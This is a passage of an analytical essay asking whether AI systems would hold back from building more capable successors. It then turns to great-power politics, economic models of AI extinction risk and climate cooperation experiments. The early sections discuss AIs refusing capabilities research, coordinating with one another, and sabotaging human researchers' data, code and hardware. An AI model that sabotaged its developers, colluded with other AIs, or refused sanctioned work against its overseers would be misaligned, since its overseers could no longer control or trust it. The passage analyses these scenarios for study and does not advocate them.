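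Critics answer that aligning a successor may be easier for an AI than for people. The online question *does the hardness of ai alignment undermine foom* summarizes Salib's argument ("foom" is slang for explosive self-improvement). One reply points out that an AI could inspect itself closely and experiment on copies of itself, and adds that the extra power might be worth having even if the successor kept only the more important goals. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems might find each other's workings easier to interpret because they "think" in the same language. Each generation would also have to align only a slightly more capable successor.

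Small steps help less if the errors add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its goals intact, the goals have about a 36% chance of surviving twenty generations. Those odds may still be good enough for an AI that expects an enormous gain.

A related objection is that a simple goal should be easier to preserve than a complicated one. A paperclip maker might then improve itself with confidence while a machine that shared the full range of human values held back, so restraint would fail in the case that worries people most. Salib replies that a simple training objective doesn't guarantee that the system will learn simple goals. Learned goals are scattered across billions of numbers inside the system, and neither people nor AIs can yet read them reliably. This reply is fair for systems trained as today's are, but it would not apply to a machine whose actual goal was simple and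 written where the machine could find it.

An AI could also improve without new training, by running many exact copies of itself or moving to faster hardware. Salib objects that self-referring goals would set the copies against each other, and that large groups often behave in ways their members do not intend. A careful AI could reduce both risks by making copies that expire when they finish a task. Salib concedes that the risk from faster hardware is relatively low. He thinks a large increase in speed might still change a system's priorities, and that people would have a better chance of noticing an AI that was trying to build a chip factory. The argument is therefore strongest against retraining and much weaker against copying and faster hardware, which could improve an AI considerably.

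### Which ability comes first

An AI will refrain from improving itself only if it can recognise the danger, and it has no need to refrain if it can remove the danger. Salib therefore looks at three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. These could arise in six different orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
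| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

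Salib expects AI systems to gain the easiest capability first, and thinks the most likely order is recognising the risk, then self-improvement, then alignment. To recognise the risk, a system has to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs that knowledge and the skill to push machine learning beyond its current limits. Alignment is harder still, because an aligned machine is only one of the many kinds of capable machine a researcher might build. People seem to fit this ranking, since most can follow the plot of a film about dangerous robots, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment.

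The ranking depends on what counts as self-improvement. A system might improve by trial and error without being aware that it had goals, or people might use a narrow tool to design better AI. Salib calls such tools a serious danger but excludes them because his argument is about systems that rationally pursue their own goals. This keeps the argument consistent but leaves out one way stronger machines could well arise.

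Salib also argues that the dangerous orders would be less alarming if they turned out to be likely. Alignment could routinely come before self-improvement only if it were the easier problem, and in that case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve it soon. This is reassuring only if people use the solution before an AI with other goals does, because that AI would use it to align its successors with itself.

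Salib predicts from the most likely order that progress will level off for a time when AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Machines at that level would understand the risk but not yet know how to align a successor, so they would wait. People would have a chance to solve alignment first and apply it to the machines they had. No one knows how long they would have. If alignment is only slightly beyond human ability, a slightly more capable machine might solve it quickly.

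### If another system will build it anyway

People also understand the argument for caution, but they keep building more capable AI. If machines face the same incentives, perhaps they will too. Salib thinks people may be caught in an arms race, in which each developer continues because it expects the others to. An AI could reason the same way. One commenter on David Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* imagines an AI concluding that if it refuses to build its successor, another company's AI will build one. Another commenter replies that people rush ahead partly because they doubt the danger is real, and that if it is real, more capable machines would have less reason to doubt it.

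Salib's main reply is that AIs could coordinate better than people. They might show each other their code, so each could check what the others planned. Exact copies could infer one another's plans from their own. There might also be very few AIs at first, and a single AI would not need to coordinate. Salib adds that the situation may resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if everyone else does. A stag hunt is easier to resolve than a true arms race, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the others do.

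Showing code would help AIs agree to refrain only if they could understand each other's code, which Salib acknowledges may be hard. But an AI that could read another system's goals in its code would also have much of what it needs to check the goals of its own successor, so it would have less reason to refrain from building one.

Copies of one company's model can trust each other without that skill, but a copy learns little about a different company's model by examining itself. The advantage of having few AIs would also fade as people built more. If 99 of 100 AIs refrained, the other one would still build the successor. Salib suggests that the AIs might then act against human researchers too, by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. Preventing a successor would then depend on the AIs successfully sabotaging the people who run them.

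Role-playing exercises provide a little evidence. A commenter on Manheim's post describes a tabletop exercise in which every AI had goals at odds with its makers', and all of them basically refused to improve themselves explosively because they did not expect to control the result. In another game, the American AI refused to work on more capable systems until people it trusted ran the labs, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress. People play the AIs in games like these, so the exercises show that informed players find refusal plausible, but not that machines would refuse.

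### Machines that help to build their successors

Developers have already used earlier versions of Claude and ChatGPT to help build later ones. According to Manheim, AI companies plan to have increasingly independent systems take over the key tasks of researching and building superhuman AI. He expects people to make fewer of the important decisions as a result.

In 2024, Salib observed that GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, readily explained the risk argument but did not seem very good at machine learning research. That detail of his case is out of date, because GPT-4's successors are much better at research. The sequence still fits the order he expected, with recognition of the risk arriving before the ability to improve.

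The help that AI systems now give developers does not test Salib's prediction that machines would hold back from building stronger ones, because developers choose the projects, train the systems to carry them out and decide what to do with the results. A system that writes code on request may have no goals that a successor could threaten, and Salib's prediction does not cover such tools. If it does have such goals, its cooperation may only reflect its training. Manheim, who argues that AIs ought to refuse this work, accepts that companies could punish a refusal or keep trying until they got a system that complied. Testing the prediction would require a system that had its own goals, understood what a successor might do to them, and could decline without being retrained.

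Even such a system might gain little by declining. Manheim observes that today's models are building their replacements, and that a company will discard each one as it advances. Gans's paperclip AI leaves the specialist off so that it can keep making paperclips. A model that will be retired next year no matter what it does has no such future to protect. It might do better to help build a successor that has even a small chance of sharing its goals.

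## The argument that early gains prevail

A prime minister who expects to lose the next election benefits from a new trade agreement while he is in office, and any danger from the trading partner will probably fall on a successor. The political scientist David Edelstein built a theory of great-power politics on this difference in timing in *Over the Horizon* (2017).

Edelstein says in Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018), an interview about the book, that he started from a puzzle. Many people had expected the United States to constrain China's growth, yet he saw the two countries cooperating. He found a good deal of cooperation with earlier rising powers too, especially in the early years. Scholars had learned to expect conflict between rising and declining powers, and he thought they had no good explanation for the cooperation.

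### Why leaders help a rising power

Edelstein explains this by a "now-or-later dilemma", according to *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, the Takshashila Institution's review of his book. An established power can constrain a rising state now or put that off. If it acts now, it gives up profitable cooperation and may sacrifice a great deal to stop a threat that would never have appeared, because the rising state might have tolerable aims or stop rising. Albert Wolf, reviewing the book for the Modern War Institute, points out that the Soviet Union lost ground to the United States at the end of the Cold War.

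The rising state must also choose when to act. It may provoke a coalition strong enough to stop it if it asserts itself early. A patient rising state has good reason to look harmless and to offer other states something they want now. Edelstein therefore expects the two sides to have opposite time horizons, with the rising state waiting for a better future while the established power enjoys the present.

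In a short piece for Marshal Zeringue's book blog, Edelstein adds that states have an incentive to manipulate the time horizons of other states' leaders. Even insincere reassurance can work, as long as it makes other governments comfortable postponing a confrontation.

Established powers look further ahead when they change their minds about what the rising state wants. This can happen when the rising state starts to behave assertively or responds badly to what Edelstein calls a litmus test, usually a proposal or agreement that the established power designs to reveal the rising state's intentions. Edelstein admits that these tests can mislead. A state that suspects a test will behave well, while one that doesn't realise a proposal is significant may see little harm in being difficult.

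Buck-passing, in which each threatened state leaves resistance to another, might also explain inaction. Edelstein replies that it explains why states don't compete, but not why they actively cooperate. A government that only wanted someone else to deal with Germany would not need to sign agreements with Germany itself. Governments sign such agreements because they bring immediate benefits.

The rich country in the first section reasoned by backward induction that it should not trade, because it knew that its partner would eventually prefer attack to peace. The leaders Edelstein describes don't know what their partner will eventually do, and the partner works hard to keep them from finding out.

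### How office shortens a horizon

A leader may have a short horizon simply because they don't expect to be in office for long. The venture from the first section brings a gain of 10 now and an expected loss of 200 later. Suppose the leader has a 15% chance of leaving office each year, cares only about what happens while in office, and doesn't discount the future for any other reason. These figures are invented for illustration.

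The leader has an 85% chance of still being in office after one year, about 72% after two, and 0.85^T after T years. An expected loss of 200 in year T therefore counts for 200 × 0.85^T. This falls below 10 after about 18 years, so a later loss doesn't deter the leader. The rival in the first section was due to attack in year 50, when the loss counts for about 0.06.

A 15% yearly chance of leaving has the same effect on this choice as a discount rate of about 17.6%, far above any rate in the first section's table. The break-even delay depends heavily on job security.

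| Yearly chance of leaving office | Average time in office | Last year in which the loss deters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20 years | 58 |
| 10% | 10 years | 28 |
| 15% | about 7 years | 18 |
| 25% | 4 years | 10 |

If the attack were due in year 50, a secure autocrat with a 5% yearly chance of losing power would refuse the venture, while an elected leader with a 15% chance would accept it. On this reasoning, democracies should be more willing than stable autocracies to strengthen a future rival, provided that their leaders care only about their own time in office.

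That proviso matters because if the leader gives a loss after leaving office even 5% of the weight of a loss in office, the expected loss always counts for at least 10, and the gain no longer outweighs it, however distant the danger. With an ordinary discount rate of 3%, the weight needed to offset the gain rises to about 22% for a loss in year 50. A leader with some concern for a party, a reputation or grandchildren might give the loss that much weight. Insecure office can therefore explain why leaders ignore a distant rival only if they are also fairly indifferent to their successors.

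It is also unclear whose horizon matters. Edelstein told Georgetown College that he does not know whether a state has a time horizon of its own or only its leaders do. A foreign ministry whose officials serve for thirty years could restrain a minister who expects to serve for three, or it could continue a profitable partnership long after the minister who began it has left.

### When waiting is the cheaper choice

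A leader with a long horizon may also have good reason to delay stopping a rival. This is usually harder later, when the rival is stronger, but by then the leader may have learned that there is no need to stop it.

In another hypothetical example, stopping the rival would cost 100 today. There is a 0.3 chance that stopping it will prove necessary in 20 years, and by then the leader will know whether it is. If the cost grows by 5% a year, it will be about 265 in year 20. Multiplying by 0.3 and discounting at 3% a year gives about 44, so waiting costs less than half as much as acting now. If the cost grows by 10% a year, it will be about 673, and the same calculation gives about 112, so waiting is more expensive. The two options cost the same if the growth rate is about 9.4%.

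Cooperation makes waiting more attractive. Suppose trade with the rival brings the leader 2 a year until year 20, and acting now would end that trade. At a 3% discount rate, the trade is worth about 30 today. Even if the cost of stopping the rival grows by 10% a year, waiting has a net cost of about 82, which is less than the cost of acting now. A rising state that offers steady, moderate benefits can therefore lead a government to delay acting against it, even when that government fully understands the danger.

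The example assumes that the leader can still stop the rival in year 20. Waiting is riskier if the leader might be unable to do so and the rival would then inflict a loss of 1,000. With the cost growing at 5% a year and no trade to lose, acting now is cheaper if there is more than about a 46% chance that a dangerous rival will be unstoppable by then.

### Germany, the United States and Germany again

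Edelstein tests his theory on four historical cases, which the Takshashila Institution summarises. The first is Germany after 1871, which had just established itself by force in the middle of Europe. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted above all to prevent a hostile coalition around France. He drew the other major powers into treaties that served their short-term interests. He assured France that Germany had no territorial ambitions and offered diplomatic support for French expansion overseas.

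This worked for about two decades. Attitudes were already hardening when Bismarck resigned in 1890, and his more impetuous successors made the other powers more concerned about Germany's long-term aims. France and Russia formed an alliance in 1894, and Europe went to war twenty years later. But France may have had little choice in the early years. The Takshashila Institution suggests that France's internal weakness probably contributed to its feeble response, and a weak state may cooperate with a dangerous neighbour no matter how far ahead its leaders look.

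Edelstein's theory explains the rise of the United States less well. At the end of the nineteenth century, the Americans were pushing aggressively against British interests in the Americas. The theory would normally predict that such behaviour would make Britain focus on the long term. But Britain faced a more urgent threat from Germany, and it benefited from American dominance of the Western Hemisphere because this kept other European powers out. A sense of shared ethnicity and culture also helped persuade the British that American intentions were fairly benign.

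British leaders may have looked far ahead and decided, correctly, that the United States was the less dangerous of the two. It later fought on Britain's side in both world wars. Cooperation with a rising power can be a good bet, and when it is, a theory of short horizons isn't needed to explain it.

In the third case, after losing the First World War, Germany wanted to convince other powers that it was not preparing for another. Gustav Stresemann, its foreign minister in the 1920s, understood that early aggression would damage Germany's long-term goals. Germany joined a collective agreement to keep the Rhineland demilitarised. According to Edelstein's account on Zeringue's blog, Britain was too focused on short-term economic problems to deal with the possible long-term threat. The European powers relaxed the pressure that the Treaty of Versailles had put on Germany, and most of them began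 to compete with it only after Hitler took power.

This case comes closest to one in which states create their own rival. Britain and France helped Germany recover by easing the treaty's constraints, though they did not create the country. The Soviet Union went further by making economic and military deals with Germany, which invaded it in 1941.

An explanation based on time in office alone fits poorly with the speed of Germany's recovery. The Second World War began 14 years after the Rhineland agreement of 1925. In the constructed example, a leader with a 15% yearly chance of leaving office would still count an expected loss of 200 in year 14 as about 21, which outweighs a gain of 10. A British minister in that position would have gone ahead only if he thought war less likely than the example assumes, expected it later, or valued the immediate benefits more highly.

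Edelstein's fourth case is the early Cold War. He concedes that conflict was exceedingly likely once the United States and the Soviet Union were the only great powers left. He uses American judgments of Soviet intentions in Germany, Turkey and Iran to explain when Washington turned to containing the Soviet Union, not why. The Americans may have mistaken Soviet efforts to gain security for aggression.

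### Why established powers seldom strike first

Theories of preventive war predict almost the opposite of what Edelstein found. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines such a war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. A declining state reasons that it is better to fight now than later, when it will be weaker. It could try to bargain instead, but it faces a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot credibly promise to honor the bargain once it is stronger.

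Levy's earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that the strength of this motive should depend on how fast the state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to fall, how likely a future war seems, and the chances of victory. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 may be an example. In a study summarized beside Levy's later article, Dale Copeland argues that Japanese leaders expected decline because trade restrictions threatened to cut off vital resources, and that they chose war as the lesser of two evils.

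Edelstein accepts that preventive wars happen but argues that they are rarer than these theories lead people to expect. Two historical counts support him. In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2010) examined 94 wars between 1648 and 2008 that each caused at least 1,000 deaths and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. By one of his counts, dominant powers started 21 of these wars, 12 of them against weak states and none against a rising power.

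Lebow found that concern for security motivated only about 18 of the 94 wars. That category includes preventive wars and others, such as wars to protect a regime, so the number of preventive wars should be smaller still. He attributed 62 to a desire for standing, meaning rank and honour among states.

The finding that dominant powers never attacked rising ones covers fewer situations than it seems to, and it leaves out the relationship between Britain and Germany that Edelstein studied. Lebow classes only Spain, France and the United States as dominant powers since 1648, and none of them as dominant between 1815 and the First World War. Britain and Germany both count as ordinary great powers in the decades before 1914.

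In the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent identify 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell at least one place in the ranking by share of world economic production and stayed there for five years or more. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four of these cases (6% to 22%). In 11 to 15 of them, the declining power retrenched, meaning it cut its commitments and spending and relied more on allies.

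A far-sighted government may rule out preventive war even when it expects trouble, because war is costly and its outcome uncertain. The rarity of preventive war therefore doesn't show that leaders have short horizons. MacDonald and Parent explain retrenchment as a sensible way for a state to conserve its strength in a competitive world. Lebow thinks that great powers have little reason to attack rising powers, which are seldom strong enough to threaten them. He finds that great powers generally prefer to direct a rising power's aggression against third parties, and later to recognise the rising power as a great power.

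War is also the most extreme way to act early. Walker argues in *Strategies of Prevention* that a dominant state has a range of responses to a challenger, not just a choice between war and no war. The Franco-Russian alliance of 1894 was an early response to Germany that a count of wars would miss. MacDonald and Parent found that great powers in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements over five years, compared with 1.75 for great powers in general. The declining powers may have aimed some of these alliances at the states overtaking them.

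The more useful evidence on the argument from anticipated rivalry is how often states refuse trade, loans or technology to a country they expect to fear, since they give up much less by refusing than by fighting. Edelstein's cases show established powers accepting this kind of cooperation, but all four concern powers that did rise. If some states never became great powers because a stronger neighbour cut them off early, they would not appear among his cases. His cases can therefore show that early gains sometimes prevail, but not how often.

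### Short horizons or honest uncertainty

Edelstein combines two reasons for delay. A leader may care little about the distant future, or may care about it a great deal but not know what it will bring. Either reason would lead the leader to cooperate with a rising power, so a historian who sees only the cooperation cannot tell which reason was behind it.

The patient leader and the insecure leader would differ in the waiting example, where stopping the rival costs 100 today and 5% more each year. The patient leader discounts the future at 3% a year. The insecure leader has a 15% chance of leaving office each year and cares about nothing afterwards.

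| Leader | Chance that stopping the rival will be necessary | Cost of waiting, as the leader values it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | 0.3 | 44 | wait |
| Patient | 1 | 147 | act now |
| Insecure | 0.3 | 3 | wait |
| Insecure | 1 | 10 | wait |

The two leaders act differently only when they are fairly sure that the rival will be dangerous. The best evidence for short horizons would therefore be a case in which a government privately expected a serious conflict, could have acted with little sacrifice, and still delayed.

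Most of Edelstein's cases seem to involve patient leaders who wait because they are uncertain. In his account, uncertainty about the rising power is the key factor, and established powers change course when they learn more about its intentions, as a patient leader would. The insecure leader in the table waits even when certain of a distant danger, so bad news about it would hardly change that leader's course. Britain's preoccupation with its economy in the 1920s is better evidence of a short horizon, though a government with limited money might also deal first with the problem it was sure it had.

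To separate the two explanations, historians would need to measure horizons independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. Wolf's main criticism is that Edelstein never says how to do this. Other researchers have used laboratory experiments, or stand-ins such as the length of a leader's term. Without a measure, the same threat can seem to either lengthen or shorten horizons. Edelstein told Georgetown College that threats from China and Russia would make the United States focus on its short-term security, but in his essay *The Persistence of Great Power Politics* he describes the United States as becoming more attentive to the long-term threats from the same two countries.

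*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* argues that competition, rather than cooperation, will remain the norm because states cannot reliably judge one another's intentions. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* extends this argument to cases that other scholars regard as examples of mutual trust, including relations between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906. In the constructed example, the same uncertainty favours waiting if the cost of stopping the rival grows by 5% a year and acting now if it grows by 10%. Predicting what uncertain leaders will do therefore also requires some idea of how quickly they think the opportunity to act is disappearing.

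Whether a warning would help also depends on which explanation is correct. If leaders cooperate with a future rival because they doubt that it will be hostile, strong evidence of hostility could stop them. If they cooperate because they expect to be out of office before it attacks, even a perfect forecast would not change their decision.

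## How much a distant catastrophe weighs

Most leaders probably give at least a little weight to what happens after they leave office, so an enormous later loss might still outweigh a modest gain. That depends on how large a loss can be. The worst loss for a society is presumably extinction, and the economist Charles Jones has compared a chance of extinction with a very large gain.

### Extinction against faster growth

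In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He supposes that advanced AI would raise growth to 10% a year, compared with the 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, and that each year of using it would carry a 1% chance of killing everyone. The society chooses how many years to use it. Jones says he made up the risk figures, and he wants to find out what the answer depends on rather than settle it.

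The weight of a distant catastrophe depends partly on how much people value staying alive. A typical American figure is $250,000 for a year of life, about six times what the average person consumes in a year. In the model, another year of AI is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the limit is 10, so the society goes ahead until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume. With a 2% risk, the limit is 5, and the society never starts because the multiple is already about six.

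The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the last one did. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. With a 1% yearly risk and γ at 1, the society uses the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it stops after 4.5 years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a 4% chance. With γ at 3, it stops after 2.4 years and accepts about a 2% chance.

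Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about the gamble. With γ at 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and would accept the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. A person who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times their yearly consumption, and would refuse even at 1%. If the same is true of states, a poor state may reasonably begin a venture that a rich one would think reckless.

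In Jones's second model, the society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and any extinction happens immediately. He calculates the highest risk worth taking if the AI brings 10% growth, or if it immediately brings unlimited consumption. He also considers an AI that halves the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
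| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption adds little to well-being when γ is 2 or 3. With γ at 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum well-being that consumption could bring, and ordinary growth would eventually supply much of the rest. If γ is 1, well-being has no maximum, and unlimited consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1.

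Longer lives change the answer because another hundred years adds a great deal to a good life, while a fourth television adds little. The years of life gained from better medicine can also directly offset those lost to extinction. Jones gives a simple case in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. In that case, doubling everyone's lifespan would be worth up to a 50% chance of extinction.

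That result relies on adding up individual lives. Jones counts a 10% chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risks.

The calculations concern how much danger a society should accept, not what developers will do. But in a set of slides, Jones (2025) follows the 33% result by asking whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If they value extra wealth as someone with γ = 1 would, they might accept a danger that most other people would refuse.

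### What happens when the danger comes later

These results don't depend on delay, since the danger and the gain arrive together. In Jones's first model, the discount rate doesn't affect the choice, because it shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

Jones's second model can be used to calculate how a delay before the catastrophe affects the highest acceptable risk. Suppose the AI brings 10% growth at once, doesn't lengthen lives, and may kill everyone, but only after some years. The rates in the table imply that well-being counts for about 2% less with each year it lies in the future, half of that because people die of other causes. The highest acceptable risk then rises with the delay as follows.

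| Years until extinction | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| 50 | 13% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 35% | 14% |

Even certain extinction is acceptable if it is more than about 152 years away with γ at 2, or about 199 years away with γ at 3. The 152-year figure is close to the 151 years in the first section's table because, with γ at 2, the loss of everything is again only about 20 times as large as the gain. At ordinary discount rates, then, a catastrophe's size can make up for its distance for only a century or two.

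Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does, but only if the AI doesn't lengthen lives. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if life expectancy stays the same. If mortality halves, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because a patient society puts great value on the extra years its descendants would live. Patience therefore makes a founder more cautious when the venture's benefits are brief, but can make them less cautious when the benefits last as long as the danger.

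A founder can go ahead with a venture and pay to reduce its danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

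In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1% and comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. If people care only about themselves, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If they also value one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

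This model does include a short delay. Over a couple of decades, a longer delay mainly gives people more time to prepare. The best yearly spending is 16.9% of output if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Because the lower rate lasts four times as long, total spending rises from about 0.85 of a year's output to about two years' worth.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending works. The best share of output to spend on safety averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly where the danger was small or spending did little to reduce it. In his main case, spending nothing becomes the best choice if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, so someone who thinks the danger very unlikely may spend nothing on safety. In January 2026 Jones told Stanford Graduate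 School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Paying for people who come later

A large, distant loss may not influence people's choices, even if it should. Researchers have tested this with climate games, in which players can give up money now to avoid a loss later.

*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet et al., 2013) describes a game played in groups of six. Each player received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, it averted "dangerous climate change" and each player earned another €45. If it fell short, the players would very probably lose that €45. Players kept whatever they had not contributed. They were anonymous and could not punish one another.

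The researchers varied what happened to the €45. Players in some groups would receive it the next day, and players in others seven weeks later. For a third set of groups, the researchers would use it to plant oak trees, which would benefit the climate several decades later but bring the players nothing. About 70% of the next-day groups reached the target. None of the 11 tree groups did, although one collected €116. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect than the tree planting.

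The payoffs help explain the difference. If all six players contribute €20, each ends with €65. If nobody contributes and there is a 10% chance of keeping the €45, each ends with €44.50 on average. A player would prefer the second outcome only if they valued money paid in seven weeks at less than half its face value, and few people are that impatient. In the tree version, contributing €20 leaves a player €20 poorer. The tree groups' failure may therefore have had more to do with who would benefit than with the delay.

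*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which Wade-Benzoni varied distance in time and social distance separately. She gave university staff $7 to divide between themselves and a later participant, whose share she would increase by half. She told some that the other person would take part the same day, and others that it would be six months later. The other person was either a colleague or a student at a different university. People left less money when the recipient was further away in time or was a stranger.

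A founder whose successors will face the rival is in much the same position as the tree groups. But cooperation required more generosity from the tree groups than from the leader in the previous section, for whom a 5% weight on losses after leaving office could be enough to offset the gain. In the tree game, full cooperation was worthwhile only if a player valued planting at least roughly half as much as money in his own pocket. The players may still have cared about later generations, despite the groups' failure. Many contributed at first, and some may have stopped because they didn't trust the others to continue.

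Hurlstone and colleagues repeated the game in Australia with 180 people, ten groups for each version. Cooperation was again high when players would get their money the next day and low when it would go into trees. A third version also used trees, but the players read three short messages during the game. One reminded them that they would die and leave something behind, another that future people have no say in present decisions, and the last that earlier generations had made sacrifices in the Second World War. With these messages, cooperation recovered. Because all the players in that version read all three, the result doesn't show which one worked. It also doesn't show whether the messages would still work a year later.

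Jochem Marotzke, who worked on the original game, says in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection will succeed only if those who make the effort also gain something soon, for instance by exporting clean technology. By the same reasoning, a government might find it easier to refuse trade with a future rival if refusing also protected some of its own industries, though the early gain would then be part of its motive.

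A newer game by Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti casts doubt on the idea that people will act once they begin to feel the damage, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*. Groups of six again had ten rounds to reach a target. Some groups also faced extreme weather events, which cost them money unless they had already contributed enough. *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* reports that many of these groups suffered losses, but they reached the final target as often as groups without such events. As the title suggests, free riders left the other players to bear the cost. Early damage may well have convinced the players that the danger was real without persuading them to pay for one another.

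The danger in these games is a hazard rather than a rival, so the results can show how people treat a later loss and those who will suffer it, but not how people judge an opponent. The stakes were also only tens of euros or dollars, and everyone was paid within seven weeks.

### Not knowing where disaster begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how two kinds of uncertainty about a catastrophe affect cooperation. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be left cooperation largely intact, but uncertainty about the threshold at which it would begin undermined it.

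Suppose ten countries must together pay 100 to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them 50. If nine of them pay 10 each, the tenth does best to pay the last 10, because that saves it 50. The same holds for every country as long as the others pay their share. Now suppose the damage to each country is equally likely to be 20 or 80. The average is still 50, so a country that goes by the average still pays.

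Suppose the damage is known but the required total could be anything from 50 to 150, with every amount equally likely. Within that range, each extra unit that a country pays reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This saves the country 0.5 on average but costs it 1, so it stops paying. The ten countries together would save 5 for every unit spent, so they would all be better off if they all paid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not contributing, no matter what the others do.

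If the required total lies between 95 and 105, each unit contributed reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points and the contributing country's expected loss by 5. A wider range makes each unit less valuable, and in this example cooperation stops being worthwhile for a single country when the range is wider than 50. Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction of such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. They found that players' behaviour changed sharply around it, and that cooperation succeeded when the uncertainty was small and failed when it was large.

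Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, adds that even a known threshold isn't enough if the benefit of avoiding the catastrophe is small relative to the cost. Treaties then tend to achieve only modest cuts in emissions. The size of the loss therefore matters, but a large loss cannot by itself make countries cooperate when nobody knows where the threshold is. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never reduce uncertainty about the real climate threshold to near zero.

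The threshold for a created rival may be even less clear. Several countries might sell technology to a rising power without knowing how much would make it too strong to resist. Each could expect its own next sale to add very little to the danger, even if all agreed that the eventual war would be terrible. A better estimate of the war's damage would do little to change their minds, though they might reconsider if they could better estimate the threshold.

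### When patience leads to conflict

Caring more about the future would generally have made players in the climate games contribute more, but in a bargaining game by the political scientist Dustin Tingley, it gives players a reason to fight.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) had pairs of players divide a $1 prize in each round. One player was about to become stronger and proposed how to divide it. The other, who was about to become weaker, could accept or fight. Fighting cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. Both players knew that the rising player had a 30% chance of winning a fight in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on.

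After each round, a computer determined at random whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was 30% for some players and 70% for the others. Tingley varied this chance to change how much the future mattered to players, much as insecurity in office changes how much it matters to a leader.

If the chance of another round is 30%, the declining player can expect about 80 cents from fighting at once, and about $1.07 from accepting the whole first prize and then the poor offers that would follow. The rising player can therefore prevent a war by offering 73 cents. If the chance is 70%, fighting at once brings about $2.13, while accepting the whole first prize brings only $1.56 in total, so no offer in the first round can make up for the weakness that will follow. With these numbers, peace gives way to war when the chance of another round passes 50%.

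In many games, a longer future helps people cooperate, because a player who cheats now loses the other player's cooperation later. Here the declining player will be treated badly later however well he behaves now, so the more rounds he expects, the more he stands to lose by waiting.

Tingley ran the experiment with 72 students, 36 for each chance of continuing. They played the full set of matches twice, and the table gives the share of first-round offers they rejected in the second run.

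| Offer to the declining player | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any offer | 51% | 63% |
| At least 50 cents | 45% | 61% |
| At least 70 cents | 35% | 61% |

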